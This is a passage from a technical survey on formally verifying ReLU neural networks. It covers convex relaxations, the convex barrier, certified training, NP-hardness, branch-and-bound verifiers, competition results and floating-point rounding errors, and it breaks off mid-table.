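Two other methods, DeepPoly and CROWN, keep the upper line but choose the slope of the lower line separately. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) describes the two as mathematically identical. Both methods give each neuron one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound in terms of the previous layer. To bound y from below, they replace every neuron with a positive coefficient by its lower line and every neuron with a negative coefficient by its upper line. They repeat this substitution backwards, layer by layer, until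 only the inputs remain. This preserves dependence on the inputs throughout, but at each ReLU the methods keep only one of the triangle's two lower sides, or a line between them.

The lower line for h₁ has the form h₁ ≥ s · 2x, and any slope s from 0 to 1 is sound. DeepPoly usually picks 0 or 1. With s = 0, the lower bound on y is c − (x + 1)/2, which has its minimum of c − 1 at x = 1. With s = 1, it is c + 2x − (x + 1)/2, which has its minimum of c − 2 at x = −1, a worse bound than plain intervals give. With s = 1/4, the terms in x cancel and leave c − 0.5, the same bound the full triangle gives.

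| Method | Lower bound on y | Proves the property when |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | c − 1 | c > 1 |
| Zonotope | c − 1 | c > 1 |
| Linear bounds, s = 0 | c − 1 | c > 1 |
| Linear bounds, s = 1 | c − 2 | c > 2 |
| Linear bounds, s = 1/4 | c − 0.5 | c > 0.5 |
| Triangle with linear programming | c − 0.5 | c > 0.5 |
| h₁ and h₂ relaxed together | c | c > 0 |

A good choice of slopes can therefore replace a linear program. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which Ladner and colleagues list in first place in the 2026 competition, improves its linear bounds by gradient ascent, a series of many small adjustments that each raise the lower bound. Every slope from 0 to 1 is sound, so the bound stays valid even if a poor search makes it looser.

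Linear programming takes much more computation than linear bounds. It has to solve two linear programs for each neuron, one for the lower bound and one for the upper, before it can construct the triangles in the next layer, and a practical network can have millions of neurons. Salman and colleagues used a cluster of 1,000 machines and more than 22 years of processor time to run it on fairly small image classifiers. Linear bounds need only matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do quickly, although the backward substitution has to start again for each layer.

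### Completeness of an abstraction

Computer scientists call this general approach abstract interpretation, and they call a family of covering sets, such as boxes, an abstraction. The theory has its own definition of completeness, which Giacobazzi, Logozzo and Ranzato (2015) set out in *Analyzing Program Analyses*. Let α(S) be the smallest set in the family that contains S; for intervals, this is the tightest box around S. A covering version f# of a step f is complete if

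α(f(S)) = f#(α(S)) for every set S.

The left-hand side is the box around the exact result, while the right-hand side is the result of drawing a box around the inputs first and calculating with that box. If the two are always equal, drawing the box early loses no more precision than drawing it at the end.

Intervals are complete for a single ReLU. A ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, so the smallest and largest inputs give the smallest and largest outputs. Intervals are not complete for subtraction. In the example network, the possible pairs (h₁, h₂) lie on a line from (0, 0) to (2, 1), and the exact differences run from 0 to 1. The tightest box around that line also contains (0, 1) and (2, 0), so the interval result runs from −1 to 2. No sound interval rule for subtraction could give a tighter result from that box. Giacobazzi and colleagues call such a rule the best correct approximation,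 and it can still be incomplete.

They give a similar example from ordinary programs. A loop starts at 9 and subtracts 2 until the number is no longer positive, so it ends at −1. An interval analysis represents the values −1, 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 as the range from −1 to 9. When it keeps only the integers that aren't positive, it concludes that the result is −1 or 0. A programmer who uses it to check that the result is −1 therefore gets a false alarm.

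If an abstraction is complete for a program and can express the property being checked, every alarm points to a real violation. Giacobazzi and colleagues therefore suggest ranking alarms lower when nobody can prove the analysis complete. They also prove that, for any nontrivial abstraction, no algorithm can list all the programs for which the abstraction is complete. Like Rice's theorem, this result doesn't apply to a fixed ReLU network.

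An abstraction is complete for a calculation if it loses no information that it could express, whereas a verifier is complete if it proves every property that holds. Neither kind of completeness implies the other. Suppose a network's two outputs are t + 1 and t, for t between 0 and 5. A complete interval analysis returns the tightest box, with the first output between 1 and 6 and the second between 0 and 5. This box contains the point (1, 5), so the analysis can't prove that the first output is always larger. Conversely, a verifier that uses an incomplete abstraction can still be complete if it keeps dividing the problem into smaller cases.

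### The convex barrier

Salman and colleagues showed in 2019 that a large class of methods, including zonotopes, DeepPoly and CROWN, has a common limit. Each method replaces every nonlinear function separately with a convex set, calculated over a box of bounds on that function's inputs. For ReLUs, the triangle is the tightest such set, so no method in the class can give tighter bounds than linear programming with triangles in every layer. The class also includes methods that work on the "dual" problem, where any choice of certain multipliers gives a valid bound. They prove that the best dual bound equals the best triangle bound for ReLUs and most other common functions.

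They then measured how much this limit matters. For ten images of handwritten digits, they compared the largest distance at which the triangle method could prove robustness with the smallest distance at which an attack succeeded. For networks trained normally or trained against attacks, the attack distance was 1.5 to 5 times the proven distance. The true distance lies between the two, so part of this gap may be due to the attack missing closer images that would fool the network. Solving the triangle problem exactly gave only a modest improvement over a fast approximate method, which suggests that the fast methods were already close to the limit.

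The barrier applies only to methods of this kind. It doesn't cover case splitting, or relaxations that treat several quantities jointly. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past it while still relaxing one neuron at a time, by using all the inputs of the neuron instead of only their weighted sum. Mao and colleagues give a small case that shows why this helps. On the square where x₁ and x₂ both lie between 0 and 1,

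max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The triangle relaxation uses only the fact that x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1. It bounds the ReLU above by (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, so the bound on the maximum is (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5. But x₁ is at most 1, so the ReLU is at most 1 − x₂. Adding that constraint gives the correct upper bound of 1.

Multi-neuron relaxations cover several ReLUs with one convex set. In the network with h₁ and h₂, such a set enforces h₁ = 2h₂, which makes the lower bound on y exactly c. Mao and colleagues prove that covering more neurons together doesn't always give exact bounds, even with the tightest possible convex set for each whole layer. They construct a network whose first layer can produce the points (2, 0) and (0, 2), but not the point (1, 1) halfway between them. Any convex set that contains the first two points also contains (1, 1). The remaining layers compute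 |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is at least 1 at every point the first layer can reach and 0 at (1, 1). The true minimum is therefore 1, but the relaxation can't prove a lower bound above 0.

Relaxing several layers together doesn't remove the problem either. Mao and colleagues consider methods that relax any fixed fraction of the layers at once, short of all of them. They add layers to the network that copy their input. These layers separate the two halves of the construction, so no single convex set covers both, and the error returns. They call this result the universal convex barrier, extend it to other common functions such as the sigmoid, and have checked the proofs in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics.

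This is a worst-case theorem: for a relaxation fixed in advance, it constructs a network on which that relaxation fails. For any particular ReLU network, a convex set that covers all the layers together does give exact bounds on the output. But *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* points out that finding the tightest relaxation of a whole network is no easier than the original verification problem. In practice, as Mao and colleagues also conclude, a complete verifier has to combine convex relaxation with another method. The 2026 winner combines its linear bounds with case splitting and with cutting planes, which are further linear constraints that can link several neurons.

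### Choosing a network that is easy to bound

The barrier concerns bounds on a given network, but many networks compute the same function. The example network uses two hidden units to compute c + ReLU(x). For a network that computes the same function with one hidden unit, interval analysis returns the exact range, from c to c + 1. Baader, Mirman and Vechev give a similar pair of networks that compute the same function, with values between 0 and 1. On the same inputs, interval analysis gives bounds of 0 and 1 for one network and 0 and 1.5 for the other.

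They also prove that for any continuous function f on a closed, bounded region and any error δ greater than zero, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds on every box in the region are within δ of the true minimum and maximum of f on that box. The proof cuts f into thin horizontal slices and builds each slice from small bumps on a grid. Clipping keeps each slice's error below the slice's height, and only four slices can contribute to the error. So for any accurate and robust network, there is another that is about as accurate and can be proved almost as robust using interval bounds.

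Mirman and colleagues seem to prove the opposite. They take three points on a line: −2 and 2, which should get a negative output, and 0, which should get a positive one. For any radius r below 1, the intervals around these points don't overlap, and the function 1 − |x| has the right sign on all of them. Their theorem is that no ReLU network, however large, lets interval analysis prove the correct sign for every r below 1. For example, the network 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) computes 1 − |x|, but its interval bounds on the middle interval are 1 − 2r and 1, so the proof works only for r below 0.5.

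A continuous function with the right signs must be 0 at both −1 and 1. Mirman and colleagues show that if a ReLU network takes the same value at two points, then the bounds from interval analysis include that value for some interval strictly between those points. Here, that interval lies inside the middle interval for some r below 1, so the bounds for that r include 0 and the proof fails.

The two theorems are compatible because the approximation theorem allows a different network for each radius, while the impossibility theorem rules out only a single network that works for every radius. For r = 0.99, the function 1 − |x| is at least 0.01 on the middle interval, so the approximation theorem with δ = 0.005 gives a network that can be proved correct using intervals. For r = 0.999, a smaller δ gives another such network. The margin shrinks to zero as r approaches 1, so no single δ or network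 works for every radius. In principle, the impossibility theorem is therefore not an obstacle for anyone who needs a proof only at a radius chosen in advance.

A second result by Mirman and colleagues applies at a fixed radius, but only to networks with one hidden layer. It concerns points spaced 2 apart with alternating labels, where the network must output exactly 1 or −1 at each point. For a radius α of at most 1, intervals can't prove such a network correct on 2/α + 5 or more points, with 2/α rounded up. For α = 0.5, that means nine or more points. Some one-hidden-layer networks are robust on these points, but intervals can't prove it. The networks in the approximation theorem avoid this limit by having more layers.

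Requiring exact bounds, with no δ, makes the choice of relaxation more important. Baader and colleagues consider functions made of straight pieces and ask which of them have some network with exact bounds on every box. For functions of one input:

- intervals manage those that only rise or only fall;
- DeepPoly and the triangle relaxation also manage convex ones;
- multi-neuron relaxations manage all of them.

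With two inputs, the triangle relaxation fails to give exact bounds even for max(x₁, x₂), whichever finite ReLU network computes it. This is surprising because the maximum never decreases when its inputs increase, so evaluating it at two corners of a box gives its exact range there.

Mao and colleagues prove that multi-neuron relaxations don't have this limitation. For any piecewise linear function and any one region, some network that computes the function has exact bounds under the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation. Their proof adds layers that clip the output to its true minimum and maximum, so building the network requires already knowing those values, which they acknowledge isn't practical. Clipping also works for intervals on a single region, which weakens the contrast they draw with single-neuron relaxations. On the unit square, for example, intervals bound max(x₁, x₂) between 0 and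 2, but they bound the equivalent network 1 − ReLU(1 − max(x₁, x₂)) between 0 and 1, which is exact. The impossibility result for the maximum requires exact bounds on every box, whereas the clipping theorem fixes one region beforehand.

The approximation theorem proves that a suitable network exists, but does not limit its size. In *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020) extend the theorem from ReLUs to most common nonlinear functions, but note that the known constructions are exponentially large. A grid with only two positions for each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image already has 2³⁰⁷² points. Wang and colleagues also show that no efficient construction is possible under a standard assumption in complexity theory. If there were a fast way to turn any network into one with tight interval bounds, interval analysis of the new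 network would quickly approximate the range of the old one. For a network with outputs between 0 and 1, approximating the range to within less than 1/2 is harder than the NP-complete problems. Constructing a provably robust network is therefore hard even when starting from a robust one.

### Training a network to suit the verifier

In practice, people look for such networks by training. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which measures how wrong the network's scores are on labelled examples. Certified training computes bounds on the scores over a box of inputs around each example. It then reduces the loss on the worst combination of scores the bounds allow, with the correct class at its lowest and every other class at its highest. There may be no input in the box that produces this combination, so the loss penalises loose bounds as well as real weaknesses.

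In the example network, suppose y = c + w·h₁ − v·h₂, where w and v start at 1. The interval lower bound is c − v, so training for provability tends to reduce v. With v = 0 and w = 1/2, the network still computes c + ReLU(x), and its interval bound is exact. If training reduced v to 0 but left w at 1, the bound would be just as good, but the function would change to c + 2·ReLU(x). In a real network, some changes of this kind worsen the fit to the data and others don't, which is how training for provability can reduce accuracy.

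Salman and colleagues measured how training with a relaxation affects the bounds. They first trained a small digit classifier against attacks at ε = 0.1 and found that it makes an error somewhere in the box for between 16.25% and 34.37% of test images. The best triangle method gave an upper bound of 61.59%. For a network of the same design trained with a relaxation, the exact figure was 14.45% and the triangle bound was 17.24%, so training had removed most of the looseness. The second network made errors on 4.09% of unmodified images, compared with 3.33% for the first. At ε = 0.3, training with the relaxation raised the error on unmodified images to 39.22%.

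Baader and colleagues report that interval training consistently beats training with tighter relaxations, even though interval bounds are the loosest and so penalise more impossible combinations. They cite 2022 work by Jovanović and colleagues, which found that tighter relaxations produce a loss that is harder to minimise. Interval bounds change smoothly enough with the weights for training to make steady progress. The resulting networks can still lose a lot of accuracy. On CIFAR-10 in 2021, the best certified accuracy was more than 30 percentage points below the best ordinary accuracy.

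Mirman and colleagues suggest that their impossibility theorems explain this gap, but they probably explain only part of it. The three-point theorem requires boxes that grow until they almost touch, and the boxes in image benchmarks are usually much smaller than the distance between images of different classes. The difficulty of finding a suitable network and the size it may need seem more likely causes.

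Certified training doesn't affect soundness, because the induction over layers works for any weights, but it does affect what a failed proof means. Mirman and colleagues note that for normally trained networks, such verifiers can prove robustness for only a small share of the images on which no attack succeeds. An "unknown" result for a normally trained network is therefore weak evidence of a fault, since the verifier would probably return it even if the network were robust.

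## Splitting into cases until every property is decided

When its bounds are too loose to prove a property, a verifier can divide the problem into cases and bound each one separately. Each case allows a narrower range of network behavior, so the bounds are usually tighter. For a ReLU network, the verifier can keep splitting until the bounds are exact, so it can be both sound and complete. However, the number of cases can be enormous, and most of the research aims to reduce it.

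### A finite list of linear programs

Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a ReLU network, because the network performs the same fixed sequence of operations on every input. Only the on/off state of each ReLU varies, so a network with n ReLUs has at most 2ⁿ patterns. Within one pattern, each ReLU with input z and output r reduces to linear conditions:

- on: z ≥ 0 and r = z;
- off: z ≤ 0 and r = 0.

The output is then a linear function of the input. If the region C and the condition on the output are also linear, a linear program can find the minimum of h over the inputs in C that produce this pattern. The property holds if and only if this minimum is positive for every pattern that some input in C produces.

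The network from the previous section is y = c + h₁ − h₂, where h₁ = ReLU(2x), h₂ = ReLU(x) and x is between −1 and 1. At c = 0.4, the triangle relaxation shows only that y is at least −0.1. Checking each of the four patterns gives the exact minimum of y.

| h₁ | h₂ | Inputs | y | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | −1 to 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| on | on | 0 to 1 | 0.4 + x | 0.4 |
| on | off | 0 only | 0.4 + 2x | 0.4 |
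| off | on | 0 only | 0.4 − x | 0.4 |

This procedure always finishes, so the question is decidable. But it is impractical for larger networks. An ACAS Xu network, for example, has 300 ReLUs and therefore about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible activation patterns.

### Why no fast method is likely to exist

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) claimed that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes/no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, and the NP-complete questions are the hardest in the class. A fast algorithm for any one of them would give a fast algorithm for every question in NP, and most computer scientists expect that no such algorithm exists.

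To show that it is at least as hard as the rest of NP, they translated 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses, each of which joins three literals with "or". A literal is a variable or its negation, and the problem is to find true/false values that satisfy every clause. The translation has four steps:

1. Give the network one input per variable, where 0 means false and 1 means true.
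2. Compute the negation of x as 1 − x.
3. For a clause with literals q₁, q₂ and q₃, compute 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃). This is 1 if at least one literal is 1, and 0 if all three are 0.
4. Add up the results for all the clauses.

The sum equals the number of clauses exactly when every clause is true. A counterexample to the property "the sum is always less than the number of clauses" is therefore a solution to the formula, so a fast complete verifier would solve 3-SAT quickly.

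However, a network's inputs can also lie between 0 and 1. For example, the formula "(x or x or x) and (not x or not x or not x)" has no solution, but x = 0.5 makes both clause outputs equal to 1. Katz and colleagues tried to exclude such values by requiring ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and a small number ε. At x = 0.5 and ε = 0.1 this expression is 0, so the requirement does not exclude 0.5.

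Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, pointed out flaws in the proof and repaired them. One simple repair of this step is to require ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) to be at most 0. For x between 0 and 1, this expression equals the smaller of x and 1 − x, so only 0 and 1 meet the requirement. Ladner and colleagues describe a competition benchmark that uses the translation to make 100 networks from random 3-SAT formulas with 2 to 100 variables. Half of the formulas are satisfiable, and the organisers know the right answer for each network beforehand.

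The other half of the proof must show that the question belongs to NP. Katz and colleagues proposed the counterexample itself as the certificate, since anyone can check it by running the network. Sälzer and Lange objected that this check is quick only if the counterexample has reasonably few digits, which nobody had shown. They instead used the on/off pattern of the ReLUs, which takes one bit per ReLU and can be checked in polynomial time with a linear program. Their argument implies that whenever a counterexample exists, there is also one with reasonably few digits. It also implies that the question can be decided in polynomial time for networks with a bounded number of ReLUs, however many inputs they have, so the difficulty comes from the ReLUs.

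A violated property thus always has a short certificate. Nobody has found short certificates for all properties that hold, and most computer scientists doubt that they always exist. This is one reason to expect that proving a property will take a verifier more work than finding a counterexample.

Restricting the shape of the network makes the problem very little easier. Sälzer and Lange prove that it remains NP-complete with one hidden layer and one output. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues prove the same in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) for deep networks with four neurons per layer and a single input between 0 and 1. Even with one input, the output can be a complicated curve, because each layer can fold the input interval and double the number of straight pieces in the curve.

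In their construction, one number encodes the values of all the variables. In base 4, the digit 1 stands for true and 3 for false, so "true, false" becomes 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16. These digits leave gaps between the codes in which a continuous function can rise gradually from 0 to 1. Ordinary binary digits leave no such gaps, so the function would have to jump where the first digit changes. A small subnetwork, applied n times, outputs zero only near the 2ⁿ valid codes, which excludes every other input. The problem is easy with one neuron per layer, and Bournez and colleagues leave the question open for widths of two and three.

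These theorems describe the worst case. They don't prevent a verifier from being fast on the networks people actually train.

### Reluplex: repair first, split later

The Reluplex algorithm extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear programs. Simplex keeps a current value for every variable and adjusts the values that break a bound until all bounds are satisfied or a contradiction proves that no solution exists. Reluplex treats the input z and output r of each ReLU as separate variables and temporarily allows their values to violate r = max(0, z).

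Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that amounts to y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The question is whether an input between 0 and 1 can give an output of at least 0.5. The algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. All values start at 0. The output is too low, so raise y to 0.5.
2. Because y is the sum of the two ReLU outputs, raise the first one, r₁, to 0.5.
3. The first ReLU now has input 0 and output 0.5, which is wrong, so raise its input z₁ to 0.5.
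4. Because z₁ equals x, raise x to 0.5. The second ReLU's input becomes −0.5, and its output is correctly 0.

Everything now fits, and x = 0.5 is the answer. The algorithm found it without splitting any ReLU into cases.

Repairs can also keep undoing one another, so after five repairs to the same ReLU, the program splits the problem into a case where that ReLU is on and a case where it is off. Katz and colleagues call their set of rules complete because some sequence of steps always leads to an answer, but a program following the rules could still choose other steps forever. Forcing a split after a fixed number of repairs guarantees that it stops.

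Each split also tightens the bounds on other neurons. If a ReLU's input can no longer be negative, the ReLU must be on and needs no split of its own. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about 10% of the ReLUs often settled all the others. To prove Property 3, which forbids "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching, Reluplex needed just under eight hours and 52,080 splits across 42 networks, or about 1,240 splits per network. Property 1, a limit on one score when the intruder is distant and slow, was much harder. Proofs for 41 networks took more than four and a half days, and Reluplex ran out of time on another four. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic, so its proofs weren't fully rigorous.

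### Handing the cases to a general solver

Another approach writes the whole problem as a mixed-integer linear program, which is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a ReLU whose input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the encoding adds a variable s and a switch d that must be 0 or 1:

r − s = z, 0 ≤ r ≤ u·d, 0 ≤ s ≤ −l·(1 − d).

If d = 1, then s = 0 and r = z, so the ReLU is on. If d = 0, then r = 0 and z = −s, so the ReLU is off. The solver minimizes h under these constraints.

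Solvers normally begin by letting d take any value from 0 to 1. Eliminating s and d from the constraints gives r ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), which is the upper side of the triangle relaxation, so the first bound is the triangle bound. In the example network, this bound is −0.1, which the solver reaches at x = 0 with h₂ = 0.5 and the switch for h₂ at 0.5. Setting that switch to 0 and then to 1 gives two cases, each with a minimum of exactly 0.4.

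Wide limits l and u make the triangle larger and the first bound looser, so it helps to calculate narrow limits beforehand. Sälzer and Lange note that finite limits are guaranteed only if the property restricts every input to a bounded range. Katz and colleagues tried the commercial solver Gurobi on eight simple ACAS Xu queries, with a limit of four hours each. Gurobi answered three within about a second and ran out of time on the other five. They found from its logs that it had needed to split only on those five. Reluplex answered all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds.

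### Branch and bound

Both methods resemble a more general procedure, branch and bound, which Ladner and colleagues credit for the best results in the 2026 competition:

1. Start a list that contains one case, the whole problem.
2. Take a case from the list and compute a lower bound on h. If the bound is positive, the case is proved, so drop it.
3. Otherwise, run the network on one or more inputs from the case. If h(x) ≤ 0 for any of them, return "violated".
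4. If the case is still open, split it into smaller cases that together cover it, and add them to the list.
5. Return "holds" when the list is empty, or "unknown" if time runs out first.

The procedure is sound if every bound is valid and the smaller cases together cover the original case. Where it splits affects only the running time and whether the procedure finishes.

A verifier can split the range of an input instead of the state of a ReLU. To check the property y > 0 at c = 0.4 in the example network, it can compute bounds with interval analysis and halve each piece of the range where those bounds don't prove the property.

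| Range of x | Lower bound on y | Result |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | −0.6 | split |
| −1 to 0 | 0.4 | proved |
| 0 to 1 | −0.6 | split |
| 0 to 1/2 | −0.1 | split |
| 1/2 to 1 | 0.4 | proved |
| 0 to 1/4 | 0.15 | proved |
| 1/4 to 1/2 | 0.4 | proved |

For a piece from a to a + w with a ≥ 0, interval analysis gives h₁ ≥ 2a and h₂ ≤ a + w, so y is at least c + a − w. Since a ≥ 0, this bound is at least c − w for any piece of width w. Dividing the range from 0 to 1 into three equal parts would also have worked, since 1/3 is less than 0.4.

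Splitting on h₂ takes only two cases. When h₂ is off, x is at most 0 and y = 0.4. When h₂ is on, x is at least 0, h₁ is also on, and y = 0.4 + x. This works because the verifier keeps both ReLUs as functions of x. Interval analysis on the range from 0 to 1 loses that connection and still returns −0.6, even though neither ReLU changes state in that range.

Results on the ACAS Xu benchmark show some of the progress since 2017. In the 2026 competition, three tools (α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT) each decided all 186 instances, proving 139 properties and refuting 47, with a limit of 116 seconds per instance. The hardware was different, so the comparison with 2017 doesn't isolate the effect of better algorithms. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry, attacks the network and then computes linear bounds once, without splitting. It proved 54 of the 139 properties that hold.

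### Properties that hold with nothing to spare

When c = 0, the property y ≥ 0 holds because y = ReLU(x). But any finite set of pieces includes one that contains 0 and extends some distance q to the right of it. Interval analysis gives y a negative lower bound, −q, on that piece, so the verifier keeps splitting forever. A single split on h₂ proves the property, because y = 0 in one case and y = x ≥ 0 in the other.

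Tighter bounds don't fully remove the problem. With the triangle relaxation, verification would finish after a cut at x = 0, but only because both ReLUs switch there. If they switched at x = 1/3, repeated halving would never cut at that point, and the piece containing it would always have a slightly negative bound.

Input splitting is more reliable for a strict property such as y > 0. If the property holds throughout a closed, bounded region, the minimum of y is positive, and the verifier finishes once its error on every piece is below that minimum. In the example with c = 0.01, this takes seven halvings of the range from 0 to 1.

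Splitting may still never decide a strict property that is only just violated. The network y = ReLU(x − 1/3) + ReLU(1/3 − x) computes the distance from x to 1/3, so "y > 0" fails only at x = 1/3. A verifier that halves pieces and tests their midpoints never finds this input and never proves the property. It is "complete" only in the narrower sense that it proves every strict property that holds.

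Claims that input splitting is complete therefore assume a bounded region, bounds whose error shrinks to zero as the pieces shrink, and some margin between the output and the limit. Claims that ReLU splitting is complete need no margin, but they assume that every part of the network and property is linear once the ReLUs are fixed, and that the verifier solves the final cases exactly, for instance with a linear program. Both assume exact arithmetic and unlimited time.

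*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes the claim by PyRAT's developers that their tool is complete for ReLU networks because, given enough time, it always returns true or false. PyRAT can split inputs on smaller problems and ReLUs on larger networks. The examples above show that the claim can't hold in full for a run that only halves input ranges.

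Input splitting also becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. Halving every side of a box gives 32 pieces for the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network, but 2³⁰⁷² for a CIFAR-10 image. Verifiers of image classifiers therefore usually split on ReLUs.

### Curved functions and attention

Sigmoid and tanh, two smooth S-shaped functions, have no straight pieces to split into. Let σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) be the sigmoid, and let y = σ(x) + σ(−x). Since y always equals 1, the property "y is at least 1" holds. But if a verifier encloses each sigmoid between straight lines separately, a small gap remains between the lines on every piece, and the lower bound on y stays below 1. No finite number of cuts removes the gap. With enough cuts, the verifier could still prove y > 0.99 on a bounded range, because y exceeds 0.99 by a margin.

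Attention, the mechanism by which a transformer network weighs parts of its input against each other, isn't linear even when every ReLU is fixed. It computes its weights with exponentials and a division, then multiplies them by other numbers that also depend on the input. A finite list of linear programs therefore can't decide whether a transformer has a given property.

Branch and bound still gives sound proofs for such networks, and α,β-CROWN can split the ranges of many nonlinear functions, but the argument for completeness no longer applies. Bournez and colleagues also cite results that the worst case is harder for curved functions of this kind, at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution.

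Current transformer benchmarks are small. The image benchmark in the 2026 competition has two networks with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. Its designers cut the number of layers and attention heads, and replaced one standard component, to make verification feasible.

### What the leading tools finish in time

Every practical run has a time limit, which completeness theorems do not take into account. The counts below come from the competition's 3,373 regular instances and from a benchmark of 60 instances that Kaulen chose to cover a range of difficulty.

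| Tool | Regular: proved | Regular: refuted | Regular: total decided | Selected 60: proved | Selected 60: refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 (93.8%) | 27 | 11 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 (92.1%) | 22 | 11 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 (79.4%) | 6 | 10 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 (78.2%) | 16 | 4 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 (46.0%) | 0 | 11 |

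Splitting seems to matter mainly for proofs. On the regular benchmarks, SuperSimple refuted 85% as many properties as the winner but proved only 27% as many. It returned results on only 17 of the 24 benchmarks, so missing features may explain part of the gap. The pattern is clearer on the 60 selected instances, where SuperSimple found as many counterexamples as the winner but proved nothing.

Kaulen drew the 60 instances from a much larger study of six image classifiers, all trained to be provably robust, which was supposed to make them easier to verify. For each classifier, α,β-CROWN checked robustness on 10,000 test images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 properties (4.99%), and those timeouts add up to about 35 days of running time.

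In the study, α,β-CROWN decided 42 of the 60 instances, and the other 18 timed out. In the competition, which allowed an average of six minutes per instance, the same tool decided 38. The shorter limit probably explains most of the difference.

### Counting the images that time out

Certified accuracy counts only images with a proof of robustness, so a timeout counts as a failure even though the network may well be robust on that image. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on the true share of robust images, and adding the share of timeouts gives an upper bound. The last column of the table shows this range for the six classifiers.

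| Data and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | True robust share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49–36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60–35.92% |
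| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81–30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.35–32.36% |

The ranges overlap in all three pairs, so these results don't establish whether the standard or the wide network is more robust. Certified accuracy alone can be misleading. In the first pair, it is almost six percentage points lower for the wide network, but the difference comes from images the verifier didn't decide. The verifier found counterexamples for almost the same share of images for both networks, 10.92% for the standard one and 10.76% for the wide one. We get these shares by subtracting the certified images and the timeouts from the correctly classified ones.

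Leaving the timeouts out of the calculation would raise the wide network's figure from 60.28% to 70.4%. This would be a mistake because it assumes that the undecided images are as likely to be robust as the others. The verifier timed out on those images because they were hard, so there is little reason to believe this. Counting them all as robust would give 74.61%, but that figure would not be certified.

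A longer time limit or a better verifier can raise certified accuracy without any change to the network. Anyone who reports it should therefore also report the verifier, the time limit, and the shares of images refuted and undecided. Certified accuracy alone is enough to compare two networks only if the undecided share is smaller than the difference between their scores.

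## When computer arithmetic breaks a proof

Verifiers usually prove properties of a function on real numbers, but the deployed network and the verifier itself both round their results. A proof therefore involves three separate objects:

1. the real-number network, which is the function that the weights define;
2. the verifier's own calculation, which produces the bounds;
3. the deployed network, which is the program that runs.

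Programming errors can also make a verifier wrong, but rounding can invalidate a proof even when every program does exactly what its designers intended.

### A sum that depends on its order

Most neural network software uses the 32-bit floating-point format, which stores 24 significant binary digits of each number. It can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, but between 2²⁴ and 2²⁵ it can represent only the even ones. The number 2²⁴ + 1 lies halfway between two representable numbers, and the usual rule rounds it to 2²⁴. So in 32-bit arithmetic

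(2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ = 0.

The 64-bit format stores 53 binary digits and gives the correct answer, 1. A longer format still makes this error with larger numbers. For example, (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ is 0 in 64-bit arithmetic.

The order of operations also matters. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 gives 1, but (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ gives 0 because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. A neuron may add up thousands of products, and there are more than 34 million ways to add even ten numbers two at a time. Software uses an order that suits the hardware, and on a graphics processor the order can change from one run to the next. Most verifiers receive a network as an ONNX file. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) point out in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that ONNX need not specify the order of operations, so the same file can give different outputs on different machines.

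Rounding errors are usually tiny compared with the result. Here the error is as large as the result because two huge numbers cancel and leave a small one.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

A verifier can account for its own rounding errors by outward rounding, in which it rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Each interval then contains the exact result of its step, so by induction over the layers, the final bounds are sound for the real-number network.

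Bounds that are correct for a network in real arithmetic may still not contain the outputs of the deployed network. Suppose a network computes y = (2²⁴ + x) − 2²⁴ for x between 0.5 and 1, and the property is that y is positive. In real arithmetic y equals x, so the property holds. But a 32-bit floating-point program that does the addition first returns 0 for every input in the range, which violates the property. Interval analysis gives the following bounds, depending on how the verifier computes the sum.

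| Verifier's calculation | Bounds on y | Covers the real outputs, 0.5 to 1 | Covers the 32-bit program's output, 0 |
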